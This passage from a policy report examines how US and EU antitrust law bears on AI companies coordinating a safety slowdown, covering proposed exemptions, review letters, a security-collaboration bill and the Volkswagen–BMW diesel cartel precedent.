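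Others distrust the companies' motives for seeking an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who later became one of the leaders of Trump's AI task force, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request both regulation and an exemption. He argued that regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, much more than the waiver for conversations that Amodei had described.

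The suspicion is reasonable, given what car makers allegedly did with their joint program, but it is a stronger argument against a broad exemption than against a narrow one with conditions. Antitrust law seems to be a small obstacle to sharing and testing but a large one to an enforceable limit on speed.

### Guidance, review letters and new laws

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown should have special protection. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed government guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that limit competition. Another thought that officials who weighed safety against competition would arguably be ignoring the Supreme Court's decision about the engineers.

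| Proposal | What it would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| **New guidelines** | Explain how federal agencies would judge safety agreements | States and customers could still sue |
| **A business review letter** | Tell particular companies whether the Justice Department intends to sue | The department could change its mind, and others could still sue |
| **An amended research law** | Guarantee the rule of reason for limited safety pauses | Companies could still lose |
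| **A defense for work on AI security** | Protect companies that cooperate in good faith on defined risks | Companies would have to prove that they qualified |
| **A legal duty to stop** | Require every developer to pause at a set danger level | Congress would have to choose the level |

In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. They have since begun work on new guidelines, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to cover AI safety in them. The old guidelines offered "safety zones", for example to companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent, or to research partners that faced at least three comparable independent efforts. Neither would help much with a slowdown, because a slowdown works only if nearly all the leading developers join.

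Companies could request a review letter without any new law. Felstead suggests they may hold back because the Justice Department can decline to say what it would do, which would leave them worse off than if they had not asked. The department could reduce this risk by inviting a request. A letter about a specific, limited plan would also show other companies what is acceptable.

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill that would create a defense for joint work on AI security. A summary from Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), emphasizes Chinese efforts to copy American models by training on their output. Developers often notice these attacks first, but worry about the legal risk of responding together. Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. According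 to the tracking service PRIA's summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the bill would also cover limited delays if the companies notified the Justice Department in writing. That might protect a joint delay of one dangerous model, but a general cap on progress would be harder to tie to a defined risk.

Felstead proposes amending the 1993 research law to allow pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. He also mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defense and give the companies a defense against antitrust claims. Using that act would not require a new law, but the president would have to want the agreement. Felstead thinks a legal duty to stop would be the cleanest solution but is the least likely in the near term. Senator Josh Hawley has said that "there is no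 world" in which he would give the most powerful companies an antitrust exemption.

### The European position

European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, including agreements to limit technical development. Companies can defend such an agreement by showing that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. The EU automatically exempts some joint research because it considers that such research usually brings better products sooner. That reasoning would not apply well to an agreement to delay new products.

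In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies were allowed to cooperate on the technology, but not to agree to limit its use.

The EU's antitrust chief argued in September 2026 that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior American official said at the same time that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety agreements before deciding whether they were a problem. Developers that sell in both markets would need a plan that satisfies both authorities, because American permission would not bind the European Commission.
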